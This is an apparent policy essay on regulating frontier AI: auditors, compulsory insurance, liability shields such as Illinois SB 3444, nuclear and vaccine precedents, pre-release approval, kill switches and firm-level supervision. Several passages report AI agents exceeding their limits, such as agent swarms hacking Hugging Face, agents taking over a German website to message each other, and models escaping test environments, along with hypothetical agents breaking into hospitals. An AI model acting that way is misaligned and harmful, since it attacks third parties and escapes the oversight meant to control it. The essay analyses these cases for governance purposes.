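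All these measures restrain an auditor that still depends on its clients. Changing who pays would address that dependence directly. The Assembly committee's July analysis quotes a framework in which Anthropic suggests government funding, or a pool of money from several sources, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer, subject to confidentiality. A pool would work better if the government also assigned the auditors, because a developer could not then punish a strict auditor by switching to another. Developers would reasonably want a way to object to an incompetent auditor, but this is a smaller problem than auditors depending on their clients.

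### How insurers can act as regulators

Regulation by insurance is attractive because an insurer that misses a danger has to pay the claim, whereas an auditor that misses one risks its reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) analyzes this approach in the most detail. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business, though the company did not fund the research.

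Insurance also gives a company less reason to prevent accidents, because the company no longer pays for them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to make its customers careful outweigh this effect.

Insurers can try to reduce risk by charging careful companies lower premiums, or by making every customer pay the first part of any loss. They can inspect a developer's security before agreeing to insure it and keep monitoring afterwards. They can also refuse to cover harm from models released without outside testing, so that a developer that skips the tests must pay for any such harm itself. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But critics of regulation by insurance have found cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-checking and the hiding of information.

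Trout concludes that insurance helps most where other pressures on a company are weak. If a coding tool keeps deleting customers' files, the customers will leave, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. But if a model harms a patient in a hospital that never used it, the patient isn't a customer and can't leave. Trout therefore expects insurers to do the most good by reducing catastrophic harm to third parties, especially in an industry racing for market share and run by optimistic founders. Whether they do so depends on the kind of risk, who buys the insurance, who sells it and how much the sellers compete.

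### A premium example

In a hypothetical example, a developer with $100 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm for which it would be liable. Better security would cut the chance to 0.4 percent and cost $3 million a year. Expected annual harm would fall from $10 million to $4 million, so the security is worth buying.

Without insurance, the developer probably won't buy the $3 million safety measure, because of the judgment-proof problem. It has only $100 million to lose, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by just $600,000, from $1 million to $400,000.

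Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $1 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges the expected loss plus 25 percent for costs and profit. The premium is $12.5 million without the better security and $5 million with it. The developer saves $7.5 million in premiums by spending $3 million on security, so it makes the investment.

This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the developer has spent the $3 million. If it cannot, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer has no reason to spend the money. Insurance without inspection therefore increases the risk, because the developer no longer stands to lose its own $100 million.

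Insurers would find the probability of a frontier AI catastrophe much harder to estimate than that of a car accident, because they have data on millions of car accidents but on few or no AI catastrophes. They would have to rely on tests, audits and near misses.

### Why insurance needs liability

A developer buys liability insurance because it might have to pay damages. If a legislature abolished suits over misuse, developers would have no reason to insure against them, and insurers would have no reason to inspect developers' safeguards against misuse. A hospital could still insure its own losses from misuse, but its insurer could inspect only the hospital. Insurance is therefore a poor substitute for liability, though it may make liability work better.

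Even with liability, voluntary insurance is not enough. The developer in the example would be unlikely to pay $12.5 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Weil therefore proposes making insurance compulsory.

Insurers may not want the business either. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. By January 2026, insurers had also asked governments to decide on exclusions for AI, and Brundage and colleagues urged a quick answer "one way or the other". The uncertainty is itself harmful because a developer may believe its general policy covers AI when the insurer has neither priced nor checked the risk. Brundage and colleagues also suggested that governments buying frontier AI require explicit cover. Ball adds a warning from the 1980s, when unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns unable to afford insurance or, in some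 cases, to find any.

### Compulsory cover and mutuals

Trout thinks a legislature should require insurance only from a few major developers and only for catastrophic harm, because making every AI company buy a small amount of cover would mostly insure routine losses. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could use one to comply with the law without transferring its risk to anyone else.

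Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so OpenAI would have a financial reason to care about security at Google. A single insurer would also have no rivals to undercut, and it could reduce its losses at every member by funding safety research. Trout would pair this insurer with a rule that makes the developer liable regardless of fault, or the only party liable. The insurer could then concentrate on preventing accidents instead of arguing about who was to blame.

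The same design could protect the established companies from competition. If nobody may train a frontier model without cover and only one insurer offers it, refusing cover to a newcomer amounts to banning it, and the newcomer's competitors own the insurer. The members might also agree to inspect each other leniently, since strict inspections would slow them all down. A public regulator would have to supervise the mutual's prices and its decisions to refuse cover.

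An insurer providing $1 billion of cover has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, and neither does a developer that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt. Higher coverage limits would help, but only up to the amount the mutual and its backers could pay. For larger losses, governments would have to require precautions directly.

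## Legal immunity in exchange for safety duties

Some proposals would excuse developers from paying anything for certain harms if they perform safety duties. California's SB 813 originally offered such immunity, which its author later agreed to drop. In 2026, Illinois's SB 3444 went further by offering immunity to developers that published two documents.

### What SB 3444 offered

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), that February. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" from a frontier model if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

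The bill defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A nerve-gas attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would therefore not have counted unless it also did at least $1 billion in property damage. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, instead lists weapon-making as a critical harm in its own right.

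This threshold would have had the odd effect of keeping developers liable for small disasters but not for large ones. Suppose a developer's carelessness let a terrorist make a nerve agent. The victims' families could sue the developer for negligence if the attack killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100. The family of the patient who died in the ransomware attack on the hospital could still have sued, since one death falls far below the threshold and a human directed the attack.

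The safety duties were light. The protocol had to summarize seven topics, including how the developer tested for danger and how it protected unreleased weights. It had to state "whether and how" the developer used outside assessors, so a developer could comply by writing that it used none. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that promised to monitor for misuse, then dismissed its monitoring team a month after launch, would have kept its immunity. The bill did not require an auditor or official to check the protocol or whether the developer followed it.

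Developers also had several easier ways to qualify for immunity. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated. It could instead accept the European Union's safety requirements or sign a testing agreement with a federal agency, provided it had a similar protocol in place. The agency would have gained access to the developer's models but would not have had to find them safe. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" rules. California's SB 53 had required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January, so Illinois would arguably have given them immunity for work they already had to do.

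### What victims of carelessness would lose

Suppose a developer's filter blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. An engineer switches it off during an update and forgets to switch it back on, and nobody notices for three weeks. In that time a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people.

Under ordinary negligence law, the families would have a strong case, because a reasonable company would check that such a filter was working. They could seek medical and funeral costs, the income the dead would have earned, and other damages state law allows. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness, which generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Forgetting a switch is careless but probably not reckless. The families would have a better chance if an executive had known the filter was off and postponed the repair until after a product launch, but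 they would need internal messages or a witness to prove it.

If they failed, they could sue only the terrorist and anyone else at fault. The bill created no compensation fund, did not require developers to carry insurance, and made no exception for strict liability or product liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous. She thought Illinois was "setting the bar very low" by that standard.

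A careful developer already has a defense to a negligence suit. The shield would have spared it some legal costs and the risk that a jury misjudged its precautions, but careless developers had the most to gain. Even the savings in legal costs are doubtful, because after a disaster the families' lawyers could still argue that the developer had been reckless, had not followed its protocol, or should have foreseen that a new model was more dangerous than the last.

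### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team warned in testimony of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic announced its opposition in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told Munis that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

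Cunningham soon began to back away from the immunity. According to PPC Land (2026), he told Politico it was "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief for developers. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group critical of the bill, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. However, the question, as the group described it, did not mention any safety duties in return, so the poll measures opposition to immunity itself more than to immunity in exchange for such duties.

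In May OpenAI disavowed the central provision of SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony: "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for support.

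The April testimony is consistent with that account, since the reported passages concern harmonizing state and federal rules. But the text of SB 3444 makes the account harder to accept. The bill made publishing safety protocols a condition of immunity, so without the immunity, developers would have faced no penalty for failing to publish. Cunningham had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315, which required audits and gave developers no immunity.

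The Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the action list in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The full Senate never voted on it. SB 315 became law in July.

### The White House's shield for misuse

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. This protection would be narrower than SB 3444's in some ways. It would depend on who misbehaved rather than on how many people were hurt, so it might cover the ransomware attack on the hospital, which SB 3444 would not have covered. It would probably not cover an AI agent that broke into hospitals unasked, whereas SB 3444 would have if the agent hurt enough people.

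The request would also restrict only the states, so Congress could still make developers liable under federal law. The framework would let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers, including consumer-protection and fraud laws. Negligence is a general rule, so a judge might still let the hospital patient's family sue. A judge could also read "penalize" to mean fines and punishments but not compensation for victims. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) concludes that the proposal stops short of full immunity but leaves the shield's limits unclear.

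In other ways, the White House asked for broader protection than SB 3444 offered. A developer would not have to publish or test anything to be protected, and the sentence contains no exception for recklessness. Read literally, it could protect a company that knew criminals were using its model to attack hospitals and left their accounts open. Congress would probably want to settle whether to protect such a company before turning the request into law.

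The administration's position on liability was inconsistent. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Soon afterwards, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

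### Vaccines: a compensation fund

Congress has restricted lawsuits against an industry before. In the early 1980s, so many parents sued over a whooping-cough vaccine that several manufacturers stopped making it. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most such claims to a federal program. Families file claims against the government, and Court of Federal Claims officials called special masters decide them. Families do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause.

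The program pays medical costs, lost earnings and legal fees. The 1986 act capped payments at $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. A family that rejects the program's decision can still sue the manufacturer, for example over a contaminated batch. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that families cannot sue on the ground that a vaccine should have had a safer design.

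By 2025 the program had paid roughly $5 billion to about 12,000 claimants, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs it. The court had dismissed about as many claims as it had compensated. The program is slower than its designers hoped. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years.

A fund that collects a small sum on each of millions of doses can cover vaccine injuries because they are rare and happen a few at a time. An AI catastrophe might injure all its victims at once. If a pathogen made with a model's help killed 10,000 people, payments at the vaccine program's rate of $250,000 per death would total $2.5 billion, about half of everything the program paid in its first 37 years.

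### Nuclear power: layers of insurance and a cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with nuclear power, an industry in which damage from the worst accident could exceed any company's assets. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and utilities were reluctant to build without more protection. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

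Reactor owners have since replaced most of the government's share. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors and a surcharge for legal costs, this comes to roughly $16 billion. The act caps liability at that amount but commits Congress to consider further compensation.

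Victims can still sue, and in a serious accident the companies must give up most of their defenses, including that they took reasonable care. This makes it easier for victims to win, but the act limits the total award. Its largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This was less than the $140 million of private cover available at the time, so the owners of other reactors did not have to contribute. No other accident has required them to contribute either.

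The liability cap is a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay to insure against losses above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor. That estimate depends on the probability of a very large accident. Engineers can at least model this probability for a reactor, but nobody has a comparable figure for a frontier AI model.

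### Section 230: immunity with no substitute

Section 230, part of a 1996 telecommunications law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress hoped platforms would moderate more freely if doing so could not expose them to lawsuits, but it did not make the protection depend on moderation or create a compensation fund.

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) was an early test of the law. An anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received a flood of abusive calls. He sued AOL, claiming it was slow to remove the posts, but a federal appeals court dismissed the suit even though he had told AOL about them. Zeran could have sued the person who wrote the posts, but nobody ever identified that person.

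Section 230 probably does not already protect AI developers. Tran points out that it covers material from "another" content provider, and that the law counts anyone partly responsible for creating material as its provider. A developer whose model writes a false accusation looks at least partly responsible. As of April 2026, no company had seriously raised the defense in a case about AI-generated text. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, and OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without relying on Section 230. Tran suggests that AI companies prefer not to test the question because a judge might rule that a model's output is not speech, which would also endanger their free-speech defense.

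### What conduct, checked by whom, and who pays

| Arrangement | What the company must do | Who checks | What victims can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine program | Meet federal rules on manufacture and warnings | Federal drug regulators, before and after sale | Payments from a tax-funded program, without proving fault |
| Price-Anderson Act | Hold a reactor license and carry insurance | Nuclear regulators, throughout operation | Damages up to about $16 billion in total |
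| Section 230 | Nothing | Nobody | Damages from the user who posted the material |
| SB 3444 | Publish two documents and follow one until release | A court, after a catastrophe | Damages from the developer only for intent, recklessness or unmet conditions |
| White House request | Nothing | Nobody | Damages from the misuser, and perhaps from the developer under general law |

Immunity reduces risk only if the conduct that earns it prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Publishing a protocol does little by itself. If Illinois had instead required developers to test their pathogen filters automatically every day for as long as a model was in use, the developer with the forgotten switch would have either found the mistake within a day or skipped the test and lost its immunity.

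Someone also has to check that companies are meeting their safety duties before a disaster happens. The vaccine and nuclear companies that Congress protected were already under close supervision, because regulators approve vaccines and inspect reactors. Weil told Politico that experts largely know which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but that no such consensus exists for AI. Weil thought that having the government absorb the largest AI losses without similar regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". PPC Land reports that Bullock, who had called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, favored compulsory insurance because it would make insurers study the risks.

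If the legislature also abolished victims' claims, such insurance would have little to pay for unless the law required developers or their insurers to compensate victims directly. The vaccine program compensates victims directly, without requiring proof of fault.

Price-Anderson spreads the cost of an accident over about 95 reactors, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five of them had to provide $16 billion in compensation, each would owe about $3.2 billion. The total would provide $1.6 million per death if 10,000 people died, but only $16,000 per death if a million did. Congress could promise public money for losses above $16 billion, as it did for reactors in 1957. Taxpayers would then bear the largest risks, and developers would have no financial reason to reduce them unless the government charged for the coverage or set conditions on it.

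## Government testing and approval

A government can also test a frontier model before its release and stop the release if the model looks too dangerous. This approach is meant to prevent harm, so it does not depend on a victim suing, an insurer inspecting or a company keeping its published promises. The proposals differ mainly in what officials may do after a bad test result.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1. On May 20, government testers find that the model will help troubleshoot the production of a dangerous virus if a user keeps rewording the request, though nobody knows of a terrorist who wants to use the model. If testing is voluntary, the testers found the problem only because the company gave them access, and they can only warn the company. If testing is compulsory but the government can't block a release, the company has to hand over the model but may still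 release it on June 1. If release requires approval, the company has to fix the problem first. Officials with only emergency powers would have to show that the danger was imminent, which is hard without a known plot. Officials who supervised the whole company might have heard about the problem in March, during training.

### Voluntary testing in 2026

For months the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security. Bullock dates the change in its position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. An executive order of June 1 then called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement.

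Eleven days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues also think a law requiring approval would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

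The description is fair, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat a request as an order. But a licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, which tests they must pass, how long officials may take and where a company can appeal. The administration has disclosed little of this, and The Information reported in early November that it was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell how good the tests are or whether officials treat all companies alike.

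The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, added more voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, set the deadlines, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A company that broke a voluntary commitment would owe no fine, although the June episode suggests that displeasing the administration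 can cost a company money.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require testing before release but let the developer decide whether to release the model. It would also set a deadline for CAISI, the federal testing body, after which the developer could release the model even if the tests were unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint, concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If five developers finished models in the same month and CAISI could test only two, the other three could be released untested. OpenAI previously supported stricter regulation. According to CSIS, it openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023.

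A test without a veto could still change what a developer does if victims can sue. If the company in the example released its model on June 1 and someone used it to make the virus, the families' lawyers would start with an official warning dated May 20. Few juries would think it reasonable to ignore such a warning. If a legislature had abolished those suits, the company might suffer little more than embarrassment for ignoring it. The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that the blueprint as a whole relies on liability for severe harms to give its other duties consequences, but covers that liability in a single principle. So this kind of testing works better as a supplement to liability than as a replacement for it.

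### Approval before release

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. It proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. The regime would let the government block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.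 Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found such a risk had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft greatly weakens the comparison with aircraft. A manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe, and the airliner is not approved if the evidence is unclear. Under the draft, the government would have had to show that a model was dangerous, so an unclear result would have favored release. In the example, the developer might well have won by arguing that no harm was imminent because nobody was known to be planning an attack.

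Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. The baseline for that second claim presumably includes the improvised powers the administration used in June. Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as the June framework in legislative form, but the company soon said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

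Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for stronger powers in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training, which would let officials act before a model is finished. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators had time to find a problem before it could affect the new model. Amodei opposes a general pause.

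On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, the clearest licensing proposal of the year, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. In September, Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also said that a law should bind every developer, not only the willing ones. The bill assigns testing to independent verification organizations, the licensed private bodies discussed earlier, so it would also have the problems caused by their dependence on clients.

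### Emergency orders

Emergency powers let the government stop a model already in use. The FRONTIER Act includes such a power, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day in July, is built around one. The second bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The idea has support from both parties. Lieu is a Democrat, the cosponsor Nathaniel Moran is a Republican, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favored a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

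These powers burden developers little in ordinary times, since nobody has to wait for permission. The government can also use them against dangers that appear only after release, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. But they work only on copies that the developer controls. In the earlier example of stolen weights, an order in May would have shut down the company's own service while the thieves went on attacking hospitals from their own machines. The same is true of an open model once people have downloaded it. In both cases, the government's last good opportunity to act comes before the weights are stolen or released.

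### Supervising the company

Laws that cover models must define which models they cover, usually by the amount of computation used in training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this is getting harder. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month, but it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and such models improve with more computing power during use, which a training threshold does not count.

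It is also unclear what counts as training. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the developer could count the wasted computation or leave it out. The same goes for computation used to generate artificial training data. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a regulator would have to decide whether the new model is covered because a covered model designed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have answers, but expect different states to choose different ones and companies to keep their models just under the threshold.

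Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, rather than individual models. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems. They cite banking and insurance as precedents, where regulators supervise the firm because its products change too fast to approve one by one. A supervisor could examine matters beyond any particular model, such as how the company guards its algorithmic secrets or whether an insider could sabotage a critical system. It could also monitor training, when dangerous traits are likely to appear first. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be.

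If algorithms keep improving, a company below the spending threshold may train a model as dangerous as last year's frontier models with nobody supervising it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by using computation to decide whether a company has any duties and money to decide how many. Entity-based rules also cannot replace judgments about models. A supervisor stationed inside the developer in the example would still need to decide whether a model that helps with viruses should be released on June 1.

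The SAFE AI Act would combine this kind of supervision with approval. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and would let states go further. Hashim and colleagues, who consider the draft the strongest of the current federal bills, report that it would also put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

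The draft would also let CAISI require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as the power to ban fully automated AI research. An approval rule that applies only at release could not do that, because a developer might spend years using one unreleased model to build a more dangerous one without selling either.

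### Harm that money cannot repair

The best argument for acting before release is that some harms leave nobody to compensate, or nobody able to pay. A court can award damages for a canceled operation or a death, but if a virus designed with a model's help killed 50 million people, a developer worth $500 billion could pay at most $10,000 per victim. Approval avoids this extreme form of the judgment-proof problem, because officials can block a release regardless of how much the developer could pay.

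Incidents in 2026 made the argument less hypothetical, though none was a catastrophe. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other OpenAI agents broke into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another, and company officials knew weeks before the public did. Jacobs complained that models were breaking out of test environments to attack other companies. A test in the week before release would come too late to prevent such escapes, which favors SAFE's checks before internal use.

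In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups also told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards, which the government should write itself. They wanted independent evaluations before both internal and public use. If the developer in the example had promised nothing about viruses, only a government with its own standard could block the model.

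### Weak tests and long delays

An approval system can't be more reliable than its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to measure loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even a model's ability to help with weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

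Even a well-run test gives limited assurance. Suppose testers try 300 times to get past the virus safeguard and fail every time. If the true success rate were 1 percent, they would have had only about a 5 percent chance of failing every time, so the rate is probably lower. But at half a percent, 10,000 attempts by attackers would still succeed about 50 times. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so the risk could be higher. A license might make customers and officials more confident than the evidence justifies.

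This objection is stronger against relying on testing alone than against testing itself. Tests can reveal things a regulator would want to know before a model is released. This year, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute showed that the newest models could break into its hardest simulated company network. Tests are better grounds for stopping a model than for certifying one as safe, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while 300 failed attacks don't prove that there is none.

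Delaying approval can also cause harm. If approval takes two months, a hospital waits two more months for a model that could have found the flaws in its software, while attackers use whatever they already have. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for an approved model that causes a disaster but rarely for a useful one that arrives late. Fixed deadlines would limit delays, but the law would have to specify what happens when a deadline passes. OpenAI proposes allowing the model's release, which would reward developers for submitting models when the agency is busiest. Holding the model back until the agency finishes would instead make companies wait because the agency lacks staff. With only about five frontier developers, adding staff seems the cheaper solution, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster than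 waiting for a private testing industry to develop.

The laws may also take effect late. Under the SAFE draft, emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators would start most of their work in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

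### Capture and political control

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. The suspicion is reasonable when a developer proposes its own regulator, and there is some evidence for it in Anthropic's October draft, which set a high threshold for blocking models and had developers pay the evaluators. Capture explains the November plan less well because that plan would let officials interrupt Anthropic's own training runs, although rules that burden a large company can still protect it from smaller rivals.

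If approval cost a developer $20 million in tests and paperwork and delayed its release by two months, a company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice the $20 million. A startup that spends $30 million a month would need another $60 million to survive the wait, and its investors might decide not to enter the market. Spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but only until they became serious competitors. Government funding for tests would remove part of the cost, and deadlines for approval decisions would reduce the rest.

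People across the political spectrum worry, for different reasons, that officials could misuse the power to approve models. An official who can block a model can punish a company that criticized the president, or approve a dangerous model made by a friend. Voluntary arrangements do not avoid this danger. In June, the Commerce Department removed a company's products under a power that nobody had designed for the purpose. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons and let a judge review them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. Court review works better against unfair refusals than unfair approvals, because a company will sue over a refusal, but the people an approved model might harm usually don't know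 they are the ones at risk.

### Approval and liability together

Government approval can coexist with lawsuits. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the case where an accounting firm's agent breaks into a hospital unasked and a patient dies, the family could therefore sue the developer even though a government evaluator had approved the model. In the ransomware case, where the model did what a criminal told it to do, the family would probably still have to rely on ordinary negligence. The bill under discussion in the Senate in September also combined approval with liability. It included both the power to block releases and a duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks.

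Government testing and developer liability each address risks that the other misses. Evaluators see the model before release, but they may overlook a weakness, and they cannot foresee later changes, such as an engineer switching off a filter the following year. The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to keep looking for problems. The possibility of a blocked release does more than the threat of damages to prevent harms too large for any company to pay for.

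Congress would have to make clear that approval does not bar lawsuits against developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims over its safety, because the device statute has a clause that overrides conflicting state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug, because the drug statute had no such clause. An AI licensing law with a clause like the one for devices could eliminate much of developer liability without mentioning liability.

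## Support for open models and rules on harmful uses

Supporters of open models want governments to help companies, universities and individuals build and share AI, and to punish people who use it to do harm. Officials cannot recall copies of a model's weights once they are public, but these supporters would rather accept that loss of control than require government approval before release. With open models, a hospital could run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to a vendor, and researchers could examine the weights without asking the developer's permission.

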